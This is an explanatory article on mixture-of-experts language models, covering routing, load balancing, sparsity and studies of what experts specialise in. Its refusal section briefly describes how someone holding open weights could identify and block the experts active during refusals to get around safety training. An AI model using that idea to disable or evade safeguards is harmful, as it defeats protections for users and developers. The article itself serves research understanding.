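# Mixture-of-experts sparsity: what experts specialise in, and what this means for interpretability and refusal

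## How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them on any given input. A small component, the router, selects which ones. Many of the largest language models have this design because it lets developers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without a matching rise in the computation needed for each word.

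The idea is older than language models. In 1992 John Hampshire and Alex Waibel described a speech recogniser with six experts for six Japanese speakers. Five of the speakers ended up with an expert each. The network handled the sixth, a man, by blending the experts for the other three men. Even in this small case, the experts divided the work only roughly as their name suggests. In a language model with thousands of experts, it is much harder to say how the work is divided, or whether a person would recognise the division at all.

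### From a dense layer to a sparse one

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models are transformers: stacks of layers through which each token passes as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector on its own, without reference to the others. Both steps produce an update, and the model adds the update to what was there before:

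hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention update + feed-forward update

The feed-forward network multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the network's neurons. In an ordinary ("dense") model, each layer uses all of its neurons for every token.

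A mixture-of-experts layer changes only the feed-forward step. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a simple case, the open model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight feed-forward networks, where a dense model has one, and a router sends each token to two of the eight. All tokens share the same attention parameters. Because only the feed-forward part is multiplied by eight, the model has 47 billion parameters, not the 56 billion that "8x7B" suggests. Each token uses about 13 billion of them.

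This saves a lot of computation but not memory, since the whole model must still be loaded. Most of the model's parameters are in the experts. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 19.1 of the 20.9 billion parameters in the feed-forward part.

### Scores, selection, weighted sum

Call the hidden state x, and suppose the layer has N experts, E₁ to E_N, of which A will process the token. The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score per expert:

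s = Wx

The score sᵢ is high when x points in roughly the same direction as row i of the matrix. It depends only on x and that row, so the document's topic and the user's intentions affect it only to the extent that earlier layers have encoded them in x. The router is also tiny. Mixtral's hidden state has 4,096 entries, so each router has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights, and all 32 routers together have about a million.

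The layer then keeps the A highest scores and turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The usual tool is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) for the selected experts, with j running over those A experts only; gᵢ = 0 for the rest

The output y is the weighted sum of what the experts produce:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

An expert with weight zero adds nothing to the sum, so the model never needs to run it.

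A layer might have four experts, two of them active for each token. If the router scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and dividing by the total gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 process the token because they have the highest scores. Their shares sum to 0.88, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A softmax over the scores 2 and 1 alone gives the same weights. If expert 1 outputs the vector (1, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or (0.73, 0.54).

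Selection has a sharp cutoff. Expert 3 had a share of 0.09 before selection and contributes nothing after it. It would still contribute nothing if its score were 0.99, just below expert 2's, but at 1.01 it would replace expert 2. A very small change in the hidden state can therefore swap one expert for another, which does not happen in a dense layer.

Models differ in how they compute the weights. The formula for OLMoE-1B-7B in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to all the experts and does not rescale after selection. With the scores above, the two active experts would keep the weights 0.64 and 0.24, and the output would shrink to (0.64, 0.47). DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and then rescales the selected values. Here that would give weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. The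 scores and the selected experts are the same in all three cases, but the mixtures differ noticeably, so one should be careful when comparing router weights across models.

A large router weight also doesn't guarantee that an expert has much effect on the token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to affect the token. The expert may still output a vector so close to zero that it stays small after being multiplied by the weight.

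### Why there is no built-in medical expert

Every layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in layer 10 is unrelated to expert 5 in layer 11. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 48 layers of 128 experts each for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 8 active per token. A token therefore passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. The next token can pass through a different 384, even if it is part of the same word.

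So it is misleading to speak of a prompt "going to" an expert. A question of twenty tokens sets off 7,680 expert selections in this model. Nor is the choice at any one layer a choice among 128 things, because what the router selects is a set of eight, and there are about 1.4 trillion such sets. (In a Mixtral layer there are 28 possible pairs.)

Nobody assigns subjects to experts. In standard training, the router and the experts learn together by predicting the next token of ordinary text. A claim that an expert processes mostly medical text therefore needs evidence from the trained model. The expert might instead process Latin word endings or tokens that follow a number, which are common in medical text but not medical in themselves.

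### Load balancing

Designers do, however, deliberately influence the routing, because training otherwise tends to concentrate the work in a few experts. An expert that does slightly better early on receives more tokens, improves by training on them, and then receives even more. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, use the term expert collapse for the result, in which a few experts take most of the input and the others go to waste. Uneven routing also slows large models, because their experts are spread over many chips and one overloaded chip delays the others.

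Load balancing is the name for training pressures that spread tokens evenly over the experts. The common method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = α Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives to expert i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If the experts are used evenly, every fᵢ and every Pᵢ is 0.25, and the sum is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. If every token goes to expert 1 with probability 1, the sum is 1. Training can lower the penalty by moving probability away from busy experts. For OLMoE-1B-7B, Muennighoff and colleagues set α to 0.01.

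Too strong a penalty harms the model, and DeepSeek relies mainly on a different method. Each expert has a bias, a number added to its score when the layer selects the top A. After every training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. The bias affects only the selection, and the weights still come from the original scores. In the worked example, the sigmoid values for experts 2 and 3 are 0.73 and 0.50. If expert 2 stays overloaded and expert 3 underloaded, the gap of 0.23 shrinks by 0.002 per step. After 116 steps, other things being equal, the token goes to experts 1 and 3 instead, with weights of about 0.64 and 0.36.

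The token has not changed during those 116 steps. Which expert processes it depends partly on how busy the experts were, which matters to anyone inferring an expert's purpose from the tokens it receives.

The amount of text over which a developer requires balance also matters. If every document must use all the experts evenly, an expert for chemistry is impossible, because a cooking blog must use it as much as a chemistry paper does. If the balance only has to hold over a large batch of mixed documents, each document can use some experts more than others. Qwen3 uses this looser kind of penalty, computed over the global batch. DeepSeek-V3 also adjusts its biases over the whole batch, and adds a very weak penalty (α = 0.0001) against extreme imbalance within one sequence. Zhang and colleagues describe a tension between balance and specialisation, and only training experiments can settle how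 much one reduces the other.

### Shared experts

Even routing has an awkward consequence. All experts receive some ordinary text, so all of them need to cope with ordinary grammar, and they may end up storing the same general knowledge many times over. Some developers therefore add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does. DeepSeek-V3 has one in each mixture-of-experts layer, next to 256 routed experts, and the layer adds its output to the weighted sum:

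y = E_shared(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Researchers disagree about the value of shared experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found them ineffective in their experiments and left them out of OLMoE. The Qwen Team used them in its Qwen2.5 mixture-of-experts design but dropped them for Qwen3. But *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model with one shared expert, and gives better knowledge sharing as a reason for including it.

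A shared expert is active on every token, so counting routing choices can't show what it does. The same is true of attention and of the few fully dense layers that many sparse models keep at the bottom of the stack (DeepSeek-V3 has three), since neither uses the router.

### How sparse the models are

Herbst and colleagues define routing sparsity as A/N, the ratio of active experts to all experts in a layer, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. A and N count routed experts only. The table gives the ratio for five closely studied models and for Kimi K3, a much larger 2026 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* dates the release of its full weights to late July. The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and those for the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts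 for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

| Model | A | N | A/N | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 47 billion | 13 billion | Jiang and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 64 | 0.125 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 32 | 0.125 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | OpenAI |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 128 | 0.063 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | Qwen Team; *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |
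| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 256 | 0.031 | 671 billion | 37 billion | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 896 | 0.018 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |

The share of active parameters is always somewhat higher than A/N, because attention and the other common parts run on every token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share is about 11%, while the routing sparsity is about 6%. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model from 2026, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active.

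The ratio affects how specialised an expert can be. If load balancing works perfectly, each expert receives a fraction A/N of all tokens. In Mixtral that is a quarter, which is too broad a share to be a narrow speciality. In Kimi K3 it is one token in 56. Two studies of "what experts do" can therefore describe experts of very different breadth. The models that researchers most often analyse are also small next to the newest ones, so it is an open question how well the results apply to those newer models.

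### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a network compute. A common difficulty is that a single neuron in a dense model rarely represents a single concept. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as legal citations and the names of fish.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting features share directions. Two neurons can hold three features if the three directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and if the network treats negative readings as zero, it recovers the feature exactly. When the first two features are present together,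 each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when the features rarely occur together. The first neuron also helps represent all three features, which makes it polysemantic. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and the interference between any two of them can be much smaller than in this example.

There were two reasons to expect sparse routing to reduce the need for features to share neurons. First, a sparse model has far more neurons than a dense model that uses the same compute per token. Second, the router filters each expert's input, so an expert that never receives program code needs no neurons for it. Herbst and colleagues cite toy-model experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which superposition decreased as routing became sparser, and their own tests on trained language models suggest the same.

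But this expectation has two weaknesses. First, the router and all the experts receive the same hidden state, and features can still share directions in that vector even when the feed-forward step is split up. Second, an expert could consist entirely of monosemantic neurons and still handle hundreds of unrelated concepts, so evidence about whether neurons are interpretable does not settle whether experts are.

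### Refusal

After its main training, a model just continues text, and it will continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it further, and this includes safety training, which teaches it to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

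A model can often produce an answer that it refuses to give, so the answer may well come out if the refusal fails. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss models' pretraining data, and a model cannot easily produce information that was missing from its training data.

OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, to get past its refusals, and that it could not then add protections or withdraw access. This is true of dense models too, but a sparse model also has separable experts and a small router that selects among them. Someone who holds the weights can record which experts are active when the model refuses, and can block those experts without retraining anything. How much this would achieve depends on which parts of the model produce refusals. These might be a handful of experts, hundreds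 of them, or mostly attention and the shared experts, which the router does not control.

The architecture does not determine what the experts of a trained model specialise in, or whether refusal depends on a few of them.

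## Counting which tokens go to which experts

The simplest way to find out what experts specialise in is to run text through a trained model and record which experts the router selects for each token. Researchers then group the tokens by a label, such as the document's subject or language, the token itself or its part of speech, and compare how often each expert is selected for each label. This requires no extra training, only the model's weights and some labelled text. Early results conflicted on whether experts specialise by subject, partly because researchers counted in different ways.

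### Comparing with the base rate

Suppose a layer has eight experts, two of them active for each token. A researcher runs 10,000 tokens of mixed text through it, 1,000 of them from medical articles. If the layer split the work evenly, each expert would process 250 medical tokens. Expert 3 processes 400, but this doesn't show that it specialises in medicine, because it also processes 4,000 of the 10,000 tokens overall, the same 40%. Expert 6 processes only 100 medical tokens, but they make up a quarter of the 400 tokens it processes, compared with a tenth of the whole text.

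| Expert | Share of all tokens | Share of medical tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 |

Expert 6, not expert 3, favours medicine, even though it receives only a quarter as many medical tokens. *RouterInterp* (2026) calculates the same ratio another way, dividing the share of an expert's tokens that come from a subject by that subject's share of the whole corpus. For expert 6 this is 25% divided by 10%, which is again 2.5. A ratio well above 1 shows a preference, but calling the expert medical can still be misleading, because three quarters of the tokens it processes are not medical.

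Many studies use an even split in place of the measured base rate. That is reasonable only if load balancing has worked on text like the text being tested. The even split also depends on whether one counts selections or tokens. For Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues put it at one eighth of all selections, and Muennighoff and colleagues put it at one quarter of all tokens. The two figures are consistent because Mixtral selects two experts per token.

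### Early findings

The first reports suggested that experts specialise in syntax. ST-MoE, a 2022 model by Barret Zoph and colleagues, has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) reports that Zoph and colleagues found experts with syntactic specialities in the encoder but no specialisation in the decoder. The large models discussed here have only a decoder, so the syntactic finding may not apply to them.

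For Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues counted how often each expert was selected in the first, middle and last layers on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The distributions were almost the same for physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, although they had expected to find experts for subjects such as mathematics or biology. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only slightly. They did see patterns of a different kind when they coloured individual tokens by expert. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and indentation in code always did, especially in the first and last layers.

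Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, tried a longer list of labels on their own open models, which have 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and two active per token. Most of their charts show one layer, since they saw no large differences between layers. The distribution of tokens across experts varied little by subject or programming language, and was similar for Assembly, Blitzmax, Java and Python. It varied more by human language. Simplified and traditional Chinese tokens both went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean tokens both went disproportionately to expert 14.

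Experts specialised most clearly in individual tokens. The token "ed" can end "preferred" or "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another", yet each went mostly to the same few experts. Related tokens also clustered in the same experts. "Have", "has" and "had" were all among the top tokens of expert 30, and "can", "will" and "would" among those of expert 31. Xue and colleagues concluded that the router chooses experts by the token's identity, regardless of context, but later experiments with controlled inputs provided evidence against this.

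Their expert 21 shows how a count by subject can mislead. It received more than its share of code and mathematics, but its top tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. It could be specialising in such tokens rather than in technical subjects.

Muennighoff and colleagues then reported clear differences between subjects in OLMoE-1B-7B. They measured the share of a subject's tokens that go to each expert, which would be 12.5% under an even split. Many experts were far above or below that. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. Token identity alone can hardly explain this, since scientific papers are full of ordinary words like "the" and "of". If that expert processed those words wherever they occurred, it would also process a large share of general web text, but tokens from that text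 were spread much more evenly across experts.

The even use of experts on web text is close to what load balancing requires, because a broad web crawl resembles the average of the training text. Expert use can be less even on text from unusual sources. DeepSeek also reported that expert use differed between domains in DeepSeek-V3.

### Why the reports differ

Some of the disagreement comes from a real difference between Mixtral and OLMoE rather than from the method. Muennighoff and colleagues also applied their measure to Mixtral and found that its experts received nearly equal shares of tokens in every layer and for every subject, much as Jiang and colleagues had found.

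The number of experts may be part of the cause, since each expert handles a quarter of all tokens in Mixtral and an eighth in OLMoE. But it can't be the whole cause, because OpenMoE's experts each handle only a sixteenth and still showed little preference for subjects.

A second possible explanation is how training began. In upcycling, developers build a sparse model by copying the feed-forward network of a trained dense model into every expert and then continuing training. The experts start out identical and may stay similar. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this is why Mixtral's experts are so alike. Xue and colleagues suspected the same, based on a social media post arguing that Mixtral came from the dense model Mistral 7B. They found that the same few experts handled a given token in DeepSeek-MoE, which its developers trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. This fits the explanation,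 but the two models also differ in size, data and number of experts.

The amount of training matters less for the router than one might expect, because routing settles early. Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE on about 5 trillion tokens, against 1.1 trillion for the smaller 32-expert OpenMoE model. After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, up to about 60% of the eight experts selected for each token matched the finished model's selection, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 40%, up to about 80% matched. In OpenMoE, the routing of the tokens that Xue and colleagues tracked hardly varied between checkpoints, even after the training objective and the mix of training text changed. The experts can still learn after the router has settled.

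The choice of corpus also matters, because a corpus divided by source is only roughly divided by subject. arXiv papers share LaTeX markup as well as scientific content, and a web crawl covers many subjects. *RouterInterp* repeats the Mixtral analysis on a newer model and finds some experts with strong preferences for particular parts of the Pile. It warns that these experts are only illustrations and recommends looking at the distribution over the whole layer. This is sensible, since OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and when each is tested on several subjects, a few striking cases prove little about the rest.

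### Parts of speech

Jiang and colleagues based their remark about syntax on a few coloured passages. Antoine and colleagues tested it systematically on six models. They took 5,000 English sentences from OntoNotes, a corpus in which annotators have labelled every word with its part of speech. Mixtral's tokeniser splits these sentences into 116,379 tokens, and each token takes the label of the word it belongs to, so both pieces of "humanities" count as nouns.

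For each layer and each part of speech, they ranked the experts by how many such tokens each received and calculated the share that went to the top A experts. They averaged this share over the layers and 13 parts of speech. In a separate test, they trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech using only the list of experts it passed through.

| Model | A of N | Even split | Share of top A experts | Accuracy from all A experts | Accuracy from the top expert only |
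|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | 51.9% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25.0% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 43.6% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 38.9% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 48.8% | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In every model, the top experts received far more tokens than an even split would give them. The most extreme case was in one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, where two of the sixteen experts received 85% of the punctuation tokens.

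These shares have the base-rate problem, though. An expert that is busy with everything would be near the top of the list for nouns, for verbs and for punctuation alike, and would raise all three scores without specialising in anything. Another of their measures avoids this. It compares the mix of parts of speech that each expert receives with the mix in the corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge:

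D = Σ_c p(c | E) log [ p(c | E) / p(c) ]

Here c runs over the parts of speech. With natural logarithms, an expert that received only one part of speech, making up 15% of the corpus, would score 1.9. The most specialised expert in each layer scored an average of 1.92 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.52 in OLMoE, but only 0.40 in Mixtral. So experts are still sensitive to parts of speech when the comparison is fair, and the effect is again weakest in Mixtral.

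It is less clear that the router responds to grammar as such. Antoine and colleagues report that guessing the most common part of speech for each word form gives an accuracy of 0.91, higher than any of the networks given the routing data. A router that responded only to word forms would therefore separate nouns from verbs rather well. Showing sensitivity to grammar itself would require testing words like "run" or "light", which change their part of speech from one sentence to another. The study also covers only English, in mostly short sentences.

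The two tests rank the models differently. OLMoE has the largest excess over an even split, at 36 percentage points, but the lowest accuracy. A model can concentrate each part of speech in a few experts and still have low accuracy if several parts of speech share the same experts.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that questions about different subjects, such as law and biology, mostly use the same experts. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 routed experts per layer, six of them active, plus two shared experts. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine broad domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

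For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed the A experts with the highest averages. They compared the lists of two domains by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of eight experts out of 64 would share one expert on average, for a similarity of about 0.07. Two lists sharing seven would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average similarity was about 0.87 in all three models, so the lists were nearly identical across domains.

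Wang and colleagues then looked for a smaller core in each layer. They took the experts that were on the list in more than 80% of the domains, and kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation in rank. They call these experts a standing committee. Each committee has between one and five members, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite four experts received 70.5% of the total router weight.

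In the paper's full results, the committee captures most of the weight in 10 of the 26 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of the 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none of the 16 in OLMoE, where its highest share is 44%. The paper's summary overstates these results by describing the committee as consistently capturing most of the weight across layers.

A bigger problem is that, unless stated otherwise, Wang and colleagues record the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts normally end the same way whatever the subject, for instance with "Answer:". A router that depended only on token identity would then select the same experts for law and biology, and a committee would appear even if the rest of the question had used quite different experts.

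Their measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, fits this suspicion. It is 0 when all experts carry equal weight and approaches 1 when a single expert carries all the weight. If every question used the same eight of OLMoE's 64 experts, equally weighted, the coefficient would be 1 − 8/64, or 0.875. The measured average is 0.896, so the model hardly varies its selection at this position. But Muennighoff and colleagues found that the same model uses its experts fairly evenly across web text as a whole. The two results are easiest to reconcile if the committee appears mainly at the end of a test question.

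Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis without multiple-choice questions, running DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the weight, but the members were mostly different. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists committees from both analyses, eight have one expert in common and six have none. This is more overlap than chance would produce, but the same group of experts does not handle all kinds of text.

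Committee members receive the kinds of tokens that a common core would plausibly handle. "Which", "What", "Suppose" and the question mark went repeatedly to the same few members across domains, as did "the", "a" and "in", while chemical symbols and financial jargon were scattered over many experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that a core handles reasoning and syntax and a periphery holds knowledge. The word lists are better evidence that the core handles syntax than that it handles reasoning, since "Suppose" is also just a common word at the start of a problem.

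They also blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.19, depending on the layer, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 0.03 to at least 0.33. These experts clearly matter for answering the questions, but they are also the ones the router selects most often at the position where the answer begins. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking random experts, or others that the router selects equally often.

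When a few experts handle much of a domain's text, they may be specific to that domain or shared by all domains. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases by selecting neurons that matter for exactly one domain and locating them among the experts. If these neurons were simply more numerous in busy experts, each domain would account for the same share of them in every expert as in the layer overall. But for every domain, in every layer examined, some experts held more than that share. A core of experts shared by all domains is therefore compatible with some experts leaning towards particular domains.

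### Domain experts and driver experts

An expert can be used often in a domain without having much effect on the output. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures frequency and effect separately in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, using television dialogue labelled for emotion, MMLU questions and school mathematics problems.

A domain expert, in their terms, is one that the router prefers on text from a given domain. The score for expert i on domain D is

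S = (1 − H) × R

where R is the fraction of inputs for which the router selects the expert, and H is the average of −p log p, with p the expert's weight among the selected experts. The idea is that H is low when the router is certain. But −p log p is also low when p is close to zero, so an expert that the router often selects with a negligible weight can get a high score too. Nor does the score contain a base rate. An expert that is busy everywhere scores well on every domain, and only a comparison between domains reveals a preference.

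A driver expert is one whose routing score strongly affects the model's predictions. To find these, Hu and colleagues changed the routing scores by a fixed amount, ran the rest of the model and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. Unlike counting, this method takes the experts' outputs into account. Driver experts had the most influence around the middle layers. On all three kinds of text, most of the experts that the router selected were general experts, which fell into neither category and had no marked preference for a domain.

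As in the committee study, question words and connectives stood out. On MMLU, driver experts were associated with tokens such as "what", "how", "because" and "therefore", and domain experts with tokens such as "treaty" and "hypertension". The distinction almost disappeared in mathematics, where "sum" and "average" were on both lists.

Hu and colleagues then multiplied the routing scores of the selected experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On the emotion task, strengthening the domain experts raised DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy from 0.608 to 0.624, and weakening them lowered it to 0.553. Accuracy rose to 0.644 with stronger driver experts and fell to 0.515 with weaker ones. The effects on MMLU were much smaller, mostly around one percentage point or less.

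The table of mathematics results probably contains an error. In each of the three models, strengthening domain experts gave the same accuracy as strengthening driver experts, to four decimal places. Identical groups would not explain the match, because weakening one group lowered Mixtral's accuracy to 0.781 and weakening the other lowered it to 0.752. The paper also doesn't compare these groups with randomly chosen experts, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to domain and driver experts.

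### What the counts leave out

Most of these studies count every selected expert equally, however small its weight, so an expert that ranks eighth of eight for every token gets the same count as one that always ranks first. Counting only the top expert avoids this but ignores the other seven, which together may contribute more to the output.

The results depend on how many experts per token are counted or activated. Jiang and colleagues measured how often neighbouring tokens share an expert in Mixtral. In the middle layer, 24% to 28% of neighbouring pairs had the same top expert, depending on the source, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance. When they counted both selected experts, 62% to 67% of pairs had one in common, only about 40% more than the 46% expected by chance. In OLMoE, the set of eight selected experts settled earlier in training than the top expert did. When Wang and colleagues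 ran OLMoE with six active experts instead of the usual eight, only 39% of the original committee members were still in the new committee, and with four, 17% were.

Because the router tends to send neighbouring tokens to the same experts, tokens from one document are not independent observations. A subject represented by only a few long documents can therefore seem to have its own experts when the routing is actually specific to those documents.

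Wang and colleagues average the router's weights, which distinguishes the eighth-ranked expert from the first-ranked but ignores the size and content of each expert's output.

Finally, legal text differs from biology text in vocabulary, punctuation, sentence length and layout as well as in subject, and any of these could cause a difference in counts. The same is true of harmful and harmless requests, whose routing *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) analyses. Separating the effect of a text's meaning from that of its wording requires inputs in which one changes while the other stays the same, and ordinary labelled corpora rarely contain them.

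## Controlled inputs and the geometry of routing

Controlled experiments change one thing at a time. A researcher can use the same word in two sentences, where it has the same meaning or different meanings, or replace one word in a sentence and keep the rest fixed.

### One word, two senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing depends on meaning in sparse models with more than 100 billion parameters. In their first experiment, they paired sentences that share a target word, used in either the same sense or different senses. "Bank", for instance, could mean a financial institution in both sentences, or a financial institution in one and the side of a river in the other. They then compared the experts that the router selected for the word in each sentence. The same-sense pairs are needed as a control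 because attention mixes information from the surrounding words into the hidden state of "bank", so any change of sentence can change the routing a little. A change in routing is evidence about meaning only if it is larger when the sense differs.

In the second experiment, Olson and colleagues kept the context fixed and replaced the target word with one of similar or different meaning. This rules out the context as a cause of differences in routing, although the substitutes can still differ in other ways, such as how common they are. They report a statistically significant effect of meaning on routing.

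The effect is statistically significant but may be small. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) lists the study among several whose findings it describes as varied and often weak. An earlier version of the study, which covered three models and did not include the word-replacement test, also warned that the number of experts might explain the effect. This worry is reasonable, since a model with more experts could look more sensitive to meaning simply because its routing is finer. A Mixtral layer has only 28 possible pairs of experts, so two senses of a word can easily end up with the same pair. A layer that selects 8 of 256 experts has about 410 trillion possible sets, so a slight shift in the hidden state is much more likely to change the set.

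Smaller demonstrations also show that context affects routing. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compares the experts that gpt-oss-20b selects for "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. The same happened with a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. Ye and colleagues traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the top-ranked expert at each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times followed visibly different paths.

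*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the largest effect, with 86% of the experts used for identical tokens differing between contexts. But the experts it studies are tiny by design (each can only add a multiple of one fixed vector), so the figure may not apply to ordinary models.

All of this conflicts with Xue and colleagues' conclusion from OpenMoE that routing depends on token identity regardless of context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think the results differ because OpenMoE had too little training, but they did not test this. Their "apple" comparison also lacks a control in which the context changes but the word's sense stays the same, so it shows that context affects routing but not that meaning is the reason.

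### Why similar hidden states get similar scores

Context can affect the router only through the hidden state. In the first layer, the hidden state mostly reflects the token itself, and attention adds more information about the surrounding text in each later layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick mainly argue that expert use follows the geometry of the hidden states, meaning which of them are close together and which are far apart.

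The argument starts from the router's formula, s = Wx. If two tokens have hidden states x and x′, their scores differ by

s − s′ = Wx − Wx′ = W(x − x′)

So the difference in scores depends only on the difference between the hidden states. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most some fixed factor, written ‖W‖. With |v| for the length of a vector v, this gives

|s − s′| ≤ ‖W‖ |x − x′|

If the hidden states are close together, the scores must be close too.

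In a simple example, a layer has two experts and hidden states of three numbers. Expert 1's score is the first number and expert 2's score is the second. A token at (2, 1, 0) gets the scores 2 and 1. A nearby token at (2.1, 0.9, 0) gets 2.1 and 0.9. The two hidden states are 0.14 apart, and so are the two pairs of scores.

Proposition 1 in the paper is a refinement of this inequality. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the r directions of greatest variation, and I − Π the operation that keeps the rest. Splitting x − x′ into these two parts gives

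|s − s′| ≤ ‖WΠ‖ |Π(x − x′)| + |W(I − Π)(x − x′)|

When nearly all the variation lies in the main directions, the last term is small, and similarity in those directions is enough to give two tokens similar scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the part of the difference outside the main directions was close to zero with r set to 1,200, out of 2,048 directions. But the actual score differences were far below the proposition's upper limit, with or without the refinement, so the limit is a poor guide to how much two tokens' scores will differ.

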